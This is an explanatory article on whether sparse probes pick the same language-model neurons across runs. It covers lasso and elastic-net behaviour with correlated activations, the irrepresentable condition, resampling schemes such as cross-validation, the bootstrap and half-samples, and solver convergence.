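# Testing whether a probe selects the same neurons again: resampling, correlated activations and stable reporting

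## What a neuron list is and what it means for it to be stable

A neuron list names a few internal units of a language model whose values together predict whether a text has some property, such as being in French or having been written by a machine. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of trained neural networks, have published such lists for parts of speech, programming languages, hallucination (fluent but false output) and many other concepts. A published list usually comes from one run of a statistical procedure on one dataset. High accuracy is good evidence that the listed neurons carry information about the concept, but it does not show whether another run on slightly different texts would return the same neurons.

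A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes long vectors of numbers called activations. A neuron is one coordinate of such a vector, so it has one value per token, high on some tokens and low or negative on others.

Researchers disagree about which vectors' coordinates count as neurons. In a transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which processes each token separately. Both parts read from and add to a running vector called the hidden state or residual stream. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use "neuron" only for the units inside the MLP, measured just after a nonlinear function is applied. That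 function acts on each unit separately, so the individual unit matters to the computation. No such function acts on the hidden state's coordinates, so one could rotate its axes, rotate the weights to match and get essentially the same model. There is therefore little built-in reason for a concept to line up with a single coordinate of the hidden state.

In an older tradition in language processing, any coordinate of any internal vector counts as a neuron. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) follow this tradition in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*. They count the 768 hidden-state coordinates at each of the 12 layers of BERT, a small older language model, for a total of 9,216 neurons. They cite earlier work that found meaningful signal in single coordinates of BERT's hidden state, which suggests that a list of such neurons can be meaningful. Readers can compare two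 neuron lists only if both use the same definition of a neuron.

A probe is a simple classifier, nearly always linear, that a researcher trains to predict the concept from the activations while the model stays fixed. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of neuron values and predicts that the concept is present when the sum passes a threshold. A sparse probe uses only a few neurons. The selector is the whole procedure that turns activations and labels into a set of neurons, and the selected set is the set of neurons that one run returns.

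### From labelled texts to a list

The method goes back to Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, who studied recurrent translation and language models in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018). Transformers have since replaced these models. They ran sentences through the network, recorded the hidden state for every word and trained a linear probe to predict a property of the word, such as its part of speech. Then they ranked the neurons by the absolute size of their weights and retrained the probe using only neurons from one end of the ranking. They trained the probe with an elastic-net penalty, which combines a term that pushes weights to zero with a term that spreads weight over neurons that behave alike. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) took a similar approach to transformers.

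Blicharz and Grunwald name the 2023 protocol of Gurnee and colleagues as their model. A run for the concept "this text is French" goes as follows.

1. Collect labelled texts. For languages, the source was proceedings of the European Parliament: 28,084 sequences of 512 tokens in nine languages, with about 11% positive examples for each language.
2. Run the texts through the fixed model and store the activations. A sequence has many tokens, so the protocol averages each neuron's value over the sequence. Every text becomes one row of numbers, with one column per neuron in the layer.
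3. Discard most of the columns. To save computing time, only the 1,024 neurons in the layer whose average value differs most between French and other texts go on to the next step.
4. Score the remaining neurons and keep the best *k*.
5. Train a fresh probe on those *k* neurons alone and measure how well it classifies texts that played no part in the training.

Scoring is where selectors differ. An exhaustive search is out of reach, since 1,024 neurons allow about nine trillion different lists of five. The plainest shortcut is the mean difference, which scores neuron *j* by

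s_j = | average of x_j over French texts − average of x_j over other texts |

and looks at each neuron without regard to the rest. An L1-penalized probe weighs all the neurons at once. It searches for the weights w that minimize

Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i (w·x_i + b))) + λ Σ_j |w_j|

where x_i holds the activations for text *i*, y_i is +1 for French and −1 otherwise, b is a constant and λ is the regularization strength. The left-hand sum is the prediction error; the right-hand term charges λ for every unit of weight. A neuron's weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero would cut the error at a rate above λ, so a larger λ generally gives a shorter list. In scikit-learn, the usual software, the setting is called C and runs the other way: smaller C, stronger penalty.

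Gurnee and colleagues used the L1 weights as one ranking among several and fixed *k* by hand. More recent work tends to keep every neuron with a non-zero weight, so λ determines the length of the list. Blicharz and Grunwald did this to find neurons that separate human from machine-written text, with 7,500 texts for each of six text generators such as GPT-4. They first rescaled every neuron to the same mean and variance. Without rescaling, the penalty, which depends on the size of the weights, would favor neurons with large raw values because they need less weight for the same effect. With C = 0.005, a run kept between 58 and 85 of the 9,216 neurons on average, depending on the generator. *H-Neurons* (2025) applied the non-zero rule to hallucination in six language models and usually selected fewer than one neuron in a thousand.

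Researchers use such lists to edit and steer models. Dalvi and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which manipulating verb-tense neurons switched a system's output between present and past tense, and *Neural FOXP2* (2026) uses a top-*k* list to steer a model's language. Lists of components also guide selective tuning, which retrains only chosen parts of a model, though *MechSparse* (2026) selects attention heads and MLPs rather than single neurons.

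### Neurons that predict a concept, and the neurons for a concept

A successful run supports the claim that these neurons suffice to predict the concept. It is tempting to read it as a stronger claim, that these are *the* neurons for the concept. Take eight texts, four of them French, and four neurons that are either on (1) or off (0):

| Neuron | French 1 | French 2 | French 3 | French 4 | Four other texts |
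|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A probe that adds A and B and predicts French when the sum reaches 1 gets all eight texts right. So does a probe that adds C and D. The two lists share no neurons, but accuracy cannot distinguish them because A + B equals C + D on every text. The L1 penalty cannot distinguish them either, because both lists use the same weights. Depending on how the software breaks the tie, a run may return {A, B}, {C, D} or all four neurons with smaller weights. None of the neurons is a duplicate of another, since each one alone gets only six texts right and A and C together get seven. A researcher who published {A, B} as "the French neurons" would be right that they predict French, but would have no grounds for implying that they are the only neurons that do.

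Exact ties are rare in real activations, but there is a good deal of evidence for near-ties. Dalvi and colleagues retrained their probe for English parts of speech on the top 10% of their translation model's neurons and got 89.1% accuracy. Retraining on the bottom 10%, which shares no neurons with the top 10%, gave 80.6%. Before retraining, with every other neuron set to zero, those same bottom neurons had given 15.8%. So a small weight in the original probe meant that the probe could do without the neuron while better ones were available, and it was a poor sign of how much information the neuron carried. The 8.5-point gap still shows that the ranking was far from arbitrary. However, both accuracies are below the 91.6% achieved by giving each word its most frequent tag regardless of context, so much of the information in either set may just be the identity of the word.

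Gurnee and colleagues compared selected neurons with random ones using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 for a perfect classifier. Averaged over models and concepts, eight neurons chosen by mean difference scored 0.890, eight chosen by L1 weight scored 0.906, and eight random neurons scored 0.755. The random neurons probably scored higher than neurons drawn from the whole layer would have, because the protocol filters each layer down to promising candidates before training any probes. A further test, on two-word terms such as "social security", avoids this problem by testing neurons one at a time. Between one and five neurons in a layer usually stood out, but the best fifty all scored high individually. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a search for the sparsest probe can miss important neurons that are redundant in the probing data.

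Which neurons are selected also depends on the selection method. Blicharz and Grunwald ran their L1 probe and a method that ranks neurons individually on the same activations. The neurons selected by both made up only 5% to 19% of all the neurons on the two lists combined, counting shared neurons once. Differences in list length partly explain this for four of the six generators, where one list was at least four times as long as the other, so most of it could not have matched. For texts by GPT-2, however, the lists had 85 and 86 neurons, and even a 19% overlap would mean only about 27 in common. Replacing the L1-selected neurons with their average values also lowered the accuracy of a probe on all 9,216 neurons by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six generators, so the remaining neurons were sufficient as well. Blicharz and Grunwald therefore call their selection "one sufficient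 subspace among others", which seems right.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) made the same correction for hallucination neurons. It repeated the procedure of *H-Neurons* across several models and datasets. The selected neurons again predicted hallucination well, and suppressing them changed the models' accuracy more than suppressing random neurons did. But the paper found no support for the claim that these specific neurons uniquely encode hallucination.

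Grading a neuron list by the accuracy of the refitted probe can also mislead. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, swapped rankings between two kinds of classifier across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual BERT. In about half of the combinations, one classifier with a random or even a reversed ranking could beat the other with its own best ranking, so the accuracy reflected the classifier at least as much as the list. They also found that the neurons that encode an attribute overlap only partly with the neurons that the model uses for it. Finding out which neurons the model uses requires changing them and measuring the effect on its output. In that test, a plain mean-difference ranking did best, although it did not excel at probing. A neuron is dedicated to a concept if it responds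 specifically to the concept and the model uses it for that concept, so showing this requires evidence from such a test as well as a good probe.

### What can change between two runs

Stability is the degree to which a selector returns the same neurons when something about the run changes, such as the data, the random seed or the regularization strength. The data can be a new sample of texts or a different subset of the old one. The seed determines, among other things, which texts go into the training split and, in some software, the order of fitting. The regularization strength directly changes the length of the list. On texts by GPT-4, Blicharz and Grunwald selected an average of 18 neurons at C = 0.001, 80 at C = 0.005 and 283 at C = 0.05.

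A probing paper can be good without testing stability. The 2023 paper by Gurnee and colleagues reports no test of whether selected sets are stable across seeds and data subsets, although Blicharz and Grunwald credit it with showing that they are. Its strength is its follow-up work on individual neurons, including ablations. Citing it is no substitute for checking the stability of a new list.

Sampling noise and redundancy are two possible explanations when a list changes. Each score is estimated from a finite number of texts, so a neuron near the cut-off can enter or leave the list by chance. More texts should reduce this noise. Redundancy means that different sets of neurons carry the same information, usually because their activations are correlated. More texts may not help with this. For example, if the activations of neurons A and B add up to the same value as those of C and D on every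 French text, more French texts won't determine which pair to list.

The remaining possibility is that the two runs were selecting neurons for different tasks. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians' names. A neuron that responds to anything political will do well if the negative examples are other people's names, while a neuron that responds to any person's name will do well if they are random words. Both datasets are labeled "politician", and swapping one for the other could produce a different list even if the selector worked perfectly both times. Changing the regularization strength can also change the task, since finding the best 18 neurons is different from finding the best 283.

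In practice, the explanations are hard to distinguish using only the lists. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* found no neurons common to the selections from all three of its question-answering datasets, and concludes that the selections are partly specific to the domain. That may well be true, but the same paper finds that L1 selection picks single representatives from clusters of correlated neurons. If the choice of representative varies by dataset, the lists could differ even if the model represents hallucination identically in all three.

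## Why correlated activations make the choice of neuron arbitrary

When an L1-penalized probe picks one neuron from a correlated group, the choice depends on which neuron happens to predict the labels best in that sample of texts. An example with two neurons is enough to work out how often the choice changes between samples and how this depends on the correlation, the number of texts and the regularization strength.

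Take two neurons, each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation ρ is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. Half of the *n* texts have the concept and carry the label y = +1, and the rest carry −1. Each neuron's score is the average of activation times label,

r_j = (1/n) Σ_i x_ij y_i

which is half the difference between the neuron's averages on the two kinds of text. The sample gap r₁ − r₂ is then the average of (x_i1 − x_i2) y_i. Multiplying by ±1 does not change a square, so this quantity has an average square of 1 + 1 − 2ρ = 2(1 − ρ). Its variance is the average square minus Δ², where Δ is the true gap, the one that unlimited texts would give. Averaging over *n* independent texts divides the variance by *n*, so the sample gap spreads around Δ with a standard deviation of about

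√((2(1 − ρ) − Δ²) / n)

Suppose ρ is 0.95, the true scores are 0.50 and 0.49, and there are 500 texts. The spread is then 0.014, which is larger than the true gap of 0.01, and the weaker neuron scores higher in about 24% of samples. Reducing the spread to half the gap would take about 4,000 texts.

The choice of neuron becomes arbitrary because of how the L1 penalty uses the comparison between the two scores, not because high correlation makes the scores harder to compare. Correlated neurons share most of their sampling noise, so the difference between their scores varies less than it would for uncorrelated neurons, where its spread would be 0.063.

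### How the lasso chooses between two neurons

The lasso is the squared-error version of the L1-penalized probe, and its solution for two neurons is simple enough to write out by hand. It minimizes

(1/2n) Σ_i (y_i − w₁x_i1 − w₂x_i2)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂|)

The error here is an average over texts, not a sum, so λ is on the same scale as the scores. Suppose that neuron 1 has the higher score and that this score is above λ. On its own, neuron 1 gets the weight r₁ − λ. Because neuron 2 is correlated with it, this weight also accounts for part of neuron 2's score and leaves r₂ − ρ(r₁ − λ). Neuron 2 enters only if this remainder is above λ, which rearranges to

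r₁ − r₂ < (r₁ − λ)(1 − ρ)

With λ = 0.35, the right-hand side is 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075. The lasso selects only neuron 1 if the sample gap is above 0.0075, only neuron 2 if it is below −0.0075, and both if it is in between. Treating the gap as normally distributed around 0.01 with a spread of 0.014 gives the first row of the table. The other rows change one setting at a time.

| Setting | Only neuron 1 | Only neuron 2 | Both |
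|---|---|---|---|
| 500 texts, λ = 0.35 | 57% | 11% | 32% |
| 500 texts, λ = 0.10 | 24% | 2% | 74% |
| 5,000 texts, λ = 0.35 | 71% | under 0.1% | 29% |
| 50,000 texts, λ = 0.35 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| 500 texts, λ = 0.35, both true scores 0.50 | 30% | 30% | 40% |

These percentages are the author's approximation, not a published result. The calculation fixes the leading score at 0.50, although it would vary by about 0.04 between samples, and ignores all other neurons. A logistic probe would give different percentages at the same λ, but its neurons compete in the same way.

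In the first row, the inclusion frequency (the share of runs that select a given neuron) is about 89% for neuron 1 and about 43% for neuron 2. The most likely published list therefore contains neuron 1 and omits neuron 2, which is almost as good. With a smaller λ, runs select both more often, but in a real model they would also select many other neurons.

At 5,000 texts, neuron 2 almost never replaces neuron 1. With more texts, the list settles on neuron 1 alone because the true gap of 0.01 is larger than 0.0075. If the true gap were below 0.0075, the list would settle on both neurons. Someone who saw neuron 1 in every run at 50,000 texts could easily conclude that it was special, even though it beats neuron 2 by only 0.01.

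As the correlation rises, the range of score gaps for which the lasso selects both neurons shrinks in proportion to 1 − ρ, while the noise in the gap shrinks only with the square root of 1 − ρ. With equal true scores and 500 texts, the lasso selects only one of the two neurons in about 60% of samples at ρ = 0.95 and about 81% at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 1 the neurons are identical, and any split of the combined weight between them does equally well. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove that the lasso has no unique solution in this case. They also write that the lasso tends to pick one variable from a highly correlated group and "does not care which one is selected".

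### How other selectors fail

In a ranking by mean difference, a neuron's near-copy has no effect on its score. Both twins make the list if their scores are well above the cut-off, but selection is unstable near it. In the example, a single score has a spread of about 0.04, so neurons whose true scores are within a few hundredths of the cut-off make the list in some samples but not others. If only one place is left for the two twins, neuron 1 gets it in 76% of samples.

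Ranking neurons by mean difference may fill a short list with near-duplicate neurons. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compared this method with ranking by L1 weight on data with correlated concepts. L1 ranking worked better for short lists, and the mean difference generally overtook it somewhere between five and ten neurons. Near-duplicates would hurt a short list most, which may explain why L1 ranking did better there.

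The elastic net adds a second charge, (λ₂/2) Σ_j w_j², to the L1 penalty. Under this charge, two weights of 0.1 cost half as much as one weight of 0.2, so sharing weight between twins is cheaper than giving it all to one of them. Zou and Hastie call the result the grouping effect and give a bound for it. In the scaling used here, which is also the one that Breheny, in *High dimensional data analysis*, uses in his lecture slides, the bound is

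|w₁ − w₂| ≤ ‖y‖ √(2(1 − ρ)) / (λ₂√n)

where ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared labels. For ±1 labels this equals √n, which leaves √(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂.

The proof starts from the fact that, at the optimum, each selected neuron's average product with the prediction errors equals λ plus λ₂ times its weight (for positive weights). Subtracting one neuron's equation from the other's cancels λ and leaves λ₂(w₁ − w₂) equal to the average of (x_i1 − x_i2) times the error. This average can't be large if the two neurons' activations are nearly the same, because the errors are no larger overall than the labels. Zou and Hastie's theorem covers weights of the same sign, and *On grouping effect of elastic net* (Zhou, 2013) shows that the same estimate holds when the signs differ. Zou's slides, *ElasticNet*, extend the result to a class of classification losses that includes the logistic loss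 of most probes.

The bound is loose at the correlations in the example. With ρ = 0.95 and λ₂ = 0.5, it allows the weights to differ by 0.63, whereas the actual weights at the true scores are 0.068 and 0.050. The condition for entry is more informative. Neuron 2 now enters if the gap is below

(r₁ − λ)(1 − ρ/(1 + λ₂))

which is 0.055 instead of 0.0075. By the same approximation as before, both neurons then enter in more than 99.9% of samples.

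Zou and Hastie found a similar difference in a simulation with 40 predictors. Only 15 mattered, and they formed three groups of five near-copies. The lasso kept a median of 11 predictors, and the elastic net kept a median of 16.

This repair works only if λ₂ is large enough. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) ranked neurons using an elastic net with both penalty strengths set to 0.00001. If the software averaged the error over examples, as is usual, the bound at ρ = 0.95 would allow weights to differ by more than 30,000, so the penalty can have done very little grouping. As λ₂ grows without limit, Zou and Hastie's rescaled version of the elastic net ignores correlations and applies a threshold to each neuron's own score, which for neurons rescaled as above is the same as ranking by mean difference. The lasso (λ₂ = 0) and the mean difference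 are therefore two ends of one family. Because λ₂ sets how readily near-copies are selected together, a paper that reports an elastic-net list without λ₂ omits much of what determines the list.

Greedy selection adds one neuron at a time and never removes any, so an early swap affects every later choice. In the earlier French example, all four on-off neurons are equally accurate alone, so the first pick is a tie. If A is picked first, the best partner is B, and if C is picked first, it is D. Changing one label or text could therefore change the first pick and replace the whole list. An exhaustive search for the best subset doesn't solve this, since {A, B} and {C, D} are equally good. Zou and Hastie describe best-subset selection as "extremely variable" because each predictor is either fully in or fully out.

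### When more data does not help

In the two-neuron example, the list of selected neurons stops changing once there are enough texts. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when this fails. They assume that a linear model generates the outcome, with a few relevant predictors and a true weight of zero for all the others. They then ask whether the lasso selects exactly the relevant predictors, with the right signs, as the sample grows.

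The answer depends on what they call the irrepresentable condition. Take an irrelevant neuron and predict it from the relevant neurons by ordinary regression. Give each regression coefficient a plus sign if that relevant neuron's true weight is positive and a minus sign if it is negative, and add them up. The total must lie between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant neuron. In symbols,

| C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(w_S) | < 1

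where *S* is the set of relevant neurons, w_S holds their true weights, C₁₁ holds the correlations among them and C₂₁ holds the correlations of the irrelevant neurons with them. Zhao and Yu prove that for a fixed number of predictors, a slightly stricter version of the condition is enough for the lasso to find the right set with a probability that approaches 1. If the condition fails, the probability does not approach 1, even if one could pick the best λ for each sample afterwards.

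With only two neurons, one of them relevant, the total is just ρ, so the condition holds unless they are perfectly correlated. Failure requires a third neuron. Zhao and Yu simulated 1,000 observations with two independent relevant predictors and a third one built as

x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓ noise

When the true weights are 2 and 3, the total is 4/3 and the condition fails. The lasso picks x₃ first and never drops it, because x₃ contains part of the signal from both relevant predictors. Its covariance with the outcome is about 3.3, compared with 2 and 3 for the relevant predictors themselves. When the true weights are −2 and 3, the two parts of the signal partly cancel, the total is 0, and the lasso can find the right pair.

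In the failing case, a larger sample makes the lasso include x₃ more reliably, so a selector can be very stable and still return the wrong set. Agreement between runs is therefore evidence against sampling noise, but not evidence that the list is right.

Zhao and Yu also drew random correlation matrices to see how often the condition holds. It held in every draw with 8 predictors and 1 relevant one, in 83% of draws with 32 predictors and 4 relevant ones, in about 20% with 256 and 32, and in none of 1,000 draws with 256 and 64. Random matrices may be a poor guide to activations, but *A variable selection approach for highly correlated predictors in high-dimensional genomic data* (2020) cites a test on real data that found the condition violated in almost all of the public genomic datasets it examined. Genomic data, like probing data, has many more columns than rows and strong correlations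 between columns. One of Zhao and Yu's guarantees requires every correlation to stay below 1/(2q − 1), where *q* is the number of relevant predictors. For 20 relevant neurons the limit is 0.026, which real activations are very unlikely to satisfy.

We can't check the condition directly for a probe without already knowing the relevant neurons and the signs of their weights. There may be no relevant set at all. Being in French is a property of the text, and the best linear predictor of it may give every neuron in the layer some small weight. The theorem is still a good reason not to assume that a larger dataset will make the list of selected neurons stable. Zhao and Yu are more optimistic about using the lasso as a first filter, since with enough data it can select all the relevant predictors, though it may add extra ones that a second search would have to remove.

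### How correlated real neurons are

How much this matters depends on how many neurons in a language model have close substitutes. The best-known figure comes from Dalvi and colleagues (2020), who studied two older models, BERT and XLNet. They took the 9,984 hidden-state coordinates of BERT, including its embedding layer, and the same number from XLNet. They recorded each neuron's activation on about 44,000 tokens, computed the correlation between every pair, and clustered the neurons using the distance 1 − |correlation|. They then kept one random neuron from each cluster and trained classifiers on these neurons for a range of language tasks. They could drop 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's without losing average accuracy.

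The 85% figure comes from a distance threshold of 0.7, at which neurons can share a cluster with a correlation of only about 0.3, so it doesn't mean that 85% of neurons have a near-copy. But about 1,500 representatives, picked at random from their clusters, carried as much task information as the full set, which makes it harder to justify attaching meaning to a particular representative.

At a stricter threshold of 0.3, about 95% of the clusters contained neurons from a single layer or from adjacent layers. This is expected because much of a hidden-state coordinate's value carries over from one layer to the next. A probe that takes all the layers as input at once, such as Blicharz and Grunwald's, may therefore select a coordinate at layer 7 in one run and at layer 8 in the next.

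The same paper reports that between 10 and 750 neurons, depending on the task, were enough to keep 97% of the accuracy. This is weaker evidence of redundancy, because the discarded neurons include irrelevant ones as well as duplicates. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) provides more direct evidence, because it compared different small sets of coordinates in BERT models retrained for specific tasks. On every task but one, the best set did nearly as well as all the coordinates, and the top five two-coordinate sets gave comparable results. But retraining may have spread the answer across the final vector, so these results may overstate the redundancy of a model that has not been retrained.

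Most pairs of MLP units, by contrast, are not near-copies. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted pairs of units with a correlation of at least 0.8 in the first, middle and last layers of two models, using yes-or-no reading questions. They found 907,352 such pairs in Phi-2 and 21,644 in Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 units per layer, so the three layers contain about 182 million within-layer pairs. About one in 8,400 of these was highly correlated.

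But a neuron's place on a list is insecure if it has even one close substitute, and pair counts are a poor measure of how many neurons have one. The 21,644 pairs could come from a single block of about 209 units that all correlate with one another, or they could involve every unit in the three layers. The counts also depend on numerical precision. Storing Phi-2's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 cut its count by 17% but raised Llama-2-7B's by 11%. Someone who probes a compressed copy of a model to save memory could therefore find a different set of near-ties.

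*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* scored each of the 348,160 MLP units in Gemma 3 4B by how much it contributes to the hidden state, and ran an L1 probe on those scores for three question-answering datasets. For each selected neuron, it found the highest correlation with any unselected neuron. These correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.97, and were above 0.7 for 19 of the 22 selections. Most of the selected neurons therefore had a plausible substitute, but there is no matching figure for randomly chosen neurons, so we can't tell whether these substitutes are unusually close.

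The paper also reports refitting the probe with a squared penalty alone, which spreads weight over correlated neurons. Only 3 of the 22 neurons selected by the L1 probe were among the top 22 in the new ranking. We would expect a small overlap if the L1 probe had given single neurons the weight of whole groups, although noise in both rankings would also lower it.

Pairwise correlations can miss redundancy that involves several neurons. In the French example, no two neurons have a correlation stronger than about 0.33, positive or negative, but A and B together can replace C and D. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) found evidence of this kind of redundancy in attention heads, the parallel units of a transformer's attention part, where linear functions of a few other heads closely approximate a head's activations. If MLP units behave the same way, correlation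 counts like those for Llama-2-7B are a lower limit on how replaceable its neurons are.

These measurements all concern what a probe can read from the activations, but the model's own computation can also be redundant. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) found this in a group of six MLP neurons involved in using "an" before a vowel. The study switched off all other MLP neurons in the six layers concerned, except some that are always active, and then tried all 64 combinations of keeping and removing the six. It measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when the model's output probabilities do not change. The divergence was between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one neuron removed, 0.65 with a particular pair removed, and 2.20 with a third neuron removed as well. Testing the neurons only one at a time would have suggested that none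 of them mattered much.

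## Choosing what to vary: data, seed, regularization strength

A stability test runs one selector many times, changing one thing between runs, and records which neurons are selected each time. The results can be stored in a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each run and a column for each neuron. *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (2020), which works with microbiome data, describes the ideal test, which draws many datasets from the same population, runs the selector on each and measures how much the selected sets vary. Someone probing a language model can rarely collect fifty independent datasets for one concept, so they have to reuse the texts they have. The result depends partly on how those texts are divided among the runs.

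| What changes | What stays the same | What a different list points to |
|---|---|---|
| The sample of texts | Source of the texts, selector, penalty | Sampling noise |
| The dataset for the concept | Selector, penalty, number of texts | Dependence on how someone collected the texts, once sampling noise is ruled out |
| The solver's seed | Texts, selector, penalty | Unfinished optimization, or a probe with no single solution |
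| The penalty | Texts, selector | Dependence on a setting |

Varying several factors at once gives a fair measure of how reliable the selection is overall, but doesn't show what makes it unreliable. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022), for example, defines a neuron's selection probability over the randomness in both the data and the selector, so a low probability could come from either.

The word "seed" is especially confusing. Blicharz and Grunwald describe their neurons as consistent across folds and seeds, but their three seeds reshuffle the texts into new folds, so both words refer to a change of texts.

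### How much data two runs share

In 5-fold cross-validation, the texts are split into five parts and the probe is trained five times, leaving out a different part each time. Each training set holds 80% of the texts. Any two training sets have 60% of all the texts in common, which is 75% of each set. If a second seed reshuffles the folds, a training set from the old split and one from the new split have, on average, 80% of each set in common.

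A bootstrap sample is *n* random draws, with replacement, from *n* texts. Each draw misses a given text with probability 1 − 1/n, so all *n* draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 37%. The sample therefore contains about 63% of the distinct texts, some of them more than once.

A half-sample contains half the texts, without repeats. Two independent half-samples share 50% of their texts on average. Complementary half-samples are the two halves of a random split of the dataset, so they share no texts. Shah and Samworth (2011) introduced them for stability selection in *Variable selection with error control*.

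Two runs that share texts also share some sampling noise. If the runs are the same size and neither repeats a text, the correlation between the noise in their average scores equals the fraction of texts they share. The correlation is 0.5 for two bootstrap samples, the same as for two independently drawn half-samples. This fits Shah and Samworth's observation that half-samples are the subsampling scheme closest to the bootstrap.

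The earlier example, with 500 texts and two neurons correlated at 0.95, shows the effect on a list. Suppose the list has one place left and the higher-scoring neuron gets it. The last two columns give the chance that two runs pick the same neuron, first for true scores of 0.50 and 0.49, then for 0.50 and 0.47. The percentages come from the same approximation as before.

| Two runs on | Share of texts in common | Same pick, true gap 0.01 | Same pick, true gap 0.03 |
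|---|---|---|---|
| Two fresh datasets of 500 texts | 0% | 64% | 97% |
| Two training sets from one 5-fold split | 75% | 81% | 97% |
| Two bootstrap samples | 63% | 71% | 90% |
| Two independent half-samples | 50% | 71% | 90% |
| Two complementary half-samples | 0% | 57% | 88% |

Cross-validation makes the near-tie look much more settled than it would be on fresh data. This matters little for the wider gap, but the near-ties are the neurons whose place on the list is in doubt. Complementary half-samples err in the other direction because each run has only 250 texts, so they measure how well two fresh datasets of that size would agree. Shah and Samworth note that the resulting frequencies are unbiased estimates of selection probability at *n*/2, but generally not at *n*.

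Haury, Gestraud and Vert (2011) tested these schemes on gene selection in *The influence of feature selection methods on accuracy, stability and interpretability*. They selected lists of 100 genes from four breast cancer datasets of 125 to 286 patients each, then compared lists from samples that shared 80% of their patients, from disjoint halves of one dataset and from separate datasets. The stability results for disjoint halves were nearly the same as those for separate datasets, but the results for overlapping samples differed, and Haury and colleagues warn that the overlapping setting may be untrustworthy. Averaging over resamples appeared to make one method more stable, but only when the samples overlapped.

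A study of circuits, the subnetworks thought to produce a model's behavior, seems to contradict this. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found less overlap between circuits from bootstrap samples (0.56 on average) than between circuits from newly generated datasets (0.79), even though bootstrap samples share data. One reason may be that a bootstrap sample has fewer distinct examples than a new dataset of the same size (see the last column of the table), so it can change selections that the new dataset would not. It is unclear whether this explains the whole difference.

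Samples can also share texts when someone tests the effect of sample size. Blicharz and Grunwald drew repeated samples of 500 to 7,500 texts and found that the lists generally agreed more as the samples grew. They could not test samples of 10,000 because that would have used up the pool. If the pool held about 10,000 texts, two samples of 7,500 would share about 75% of their texts, while two samples of 2,000 would share only about 20%. Some of the increase in agreement may therefore come from the shared texts rather than from having more data.

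### A new dataset needs a baseline

A second dataset for the same concept tests whether the list of neurons depends on the source of the texts or the choice of negative examples. Sampling noise also changes the list, so the comparison needs a baseline from within each dataset. One can compare complementary halves of dataset A with each other, do the same for dataset B, and then compare halves of A with halves of B at the same size. Only lower overlap between the datasets than within them is evidence that the datasets themselves matter. Haury and colleagues found hardly any such drop and concluded that small samples, not differences between patient groups, caused most of the instability.

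*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) applies the same logic to how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behavior. It resamples a test set of 200 prompts twice, records the difference between the two faithfulness estimates and repeats this 2,000 times. The 95th percentile of these differences is the noise floor, and any loss of faithfulness on another version of the dataset is compared with it.

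Language data may well show larger dataset effects than the cancer data did. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, compared circuits for choosing a singular or plural verb, using prompts built from different sentence templates. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups with almost no overlap between them. Wu and colleagues therefore ran their resampling test on each template separately, with four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000. Mixing the templates would have combined the effect of resampling and the effect of changing the template in one number.

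### What a seed can change

With the texts fixed, a seed can still affect the probe's starting weights or the order in which the solver processes texts and neurons. For many probes, neither should change the result. A probe with a squared penalty on its weights, including the elastic net, has a strictly convex objective. If two different sets of weights both reached the minimum, the weights halfway between them would give an even lower value, which is impossible. So there is only one solution, and every seed should lead to it.

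An L1 penalty alone does not guarantee a unique solution, as the tied pairs of French neurons showed, but exact ties are so rare that an L1-penalized probe normally has one. If the list of selected neurons changes with the solver's seed, the solver probably stopped before reaching that solution. This is more likely when neurons are strongly correlated, because moving weight from one neuron to its near-copy barely changes the objective, so the solver can stop with the wrong neuron selected.

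The remedy is to tighten the solver's tolerance and allow more iterations until the seed no longer matters. A single run is also enough to check for convergence, using each neuron's sum over all texts of its activation times the prediction error (the label, 1 or 0, minus the predicted probability). At the solution of an L1-penalized logistic probe, this sum has absolute value λ for every selected neuron and at most λ for every other neuron. If the absolute value for an unselected neuron is well above λ, the solver had not finished.

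Without a penalty, a linear probe that can classify every training text correctly has no finite solution, because doubling its weights makes all its predictions more confident and lowers the training loss again. The weights that the software returns, and any ranking of neurons by weight, therefore depend on where training started and when it stopped. This usually happens when there are more neurons than texts. Blicharz and Grunwald had 9,216 neurons and 6,000 training texts per fold, so an unpenalized probe could almost certainly have separated their classes. Adding a penalty would solve this problem, which averaging over seeds would hide.

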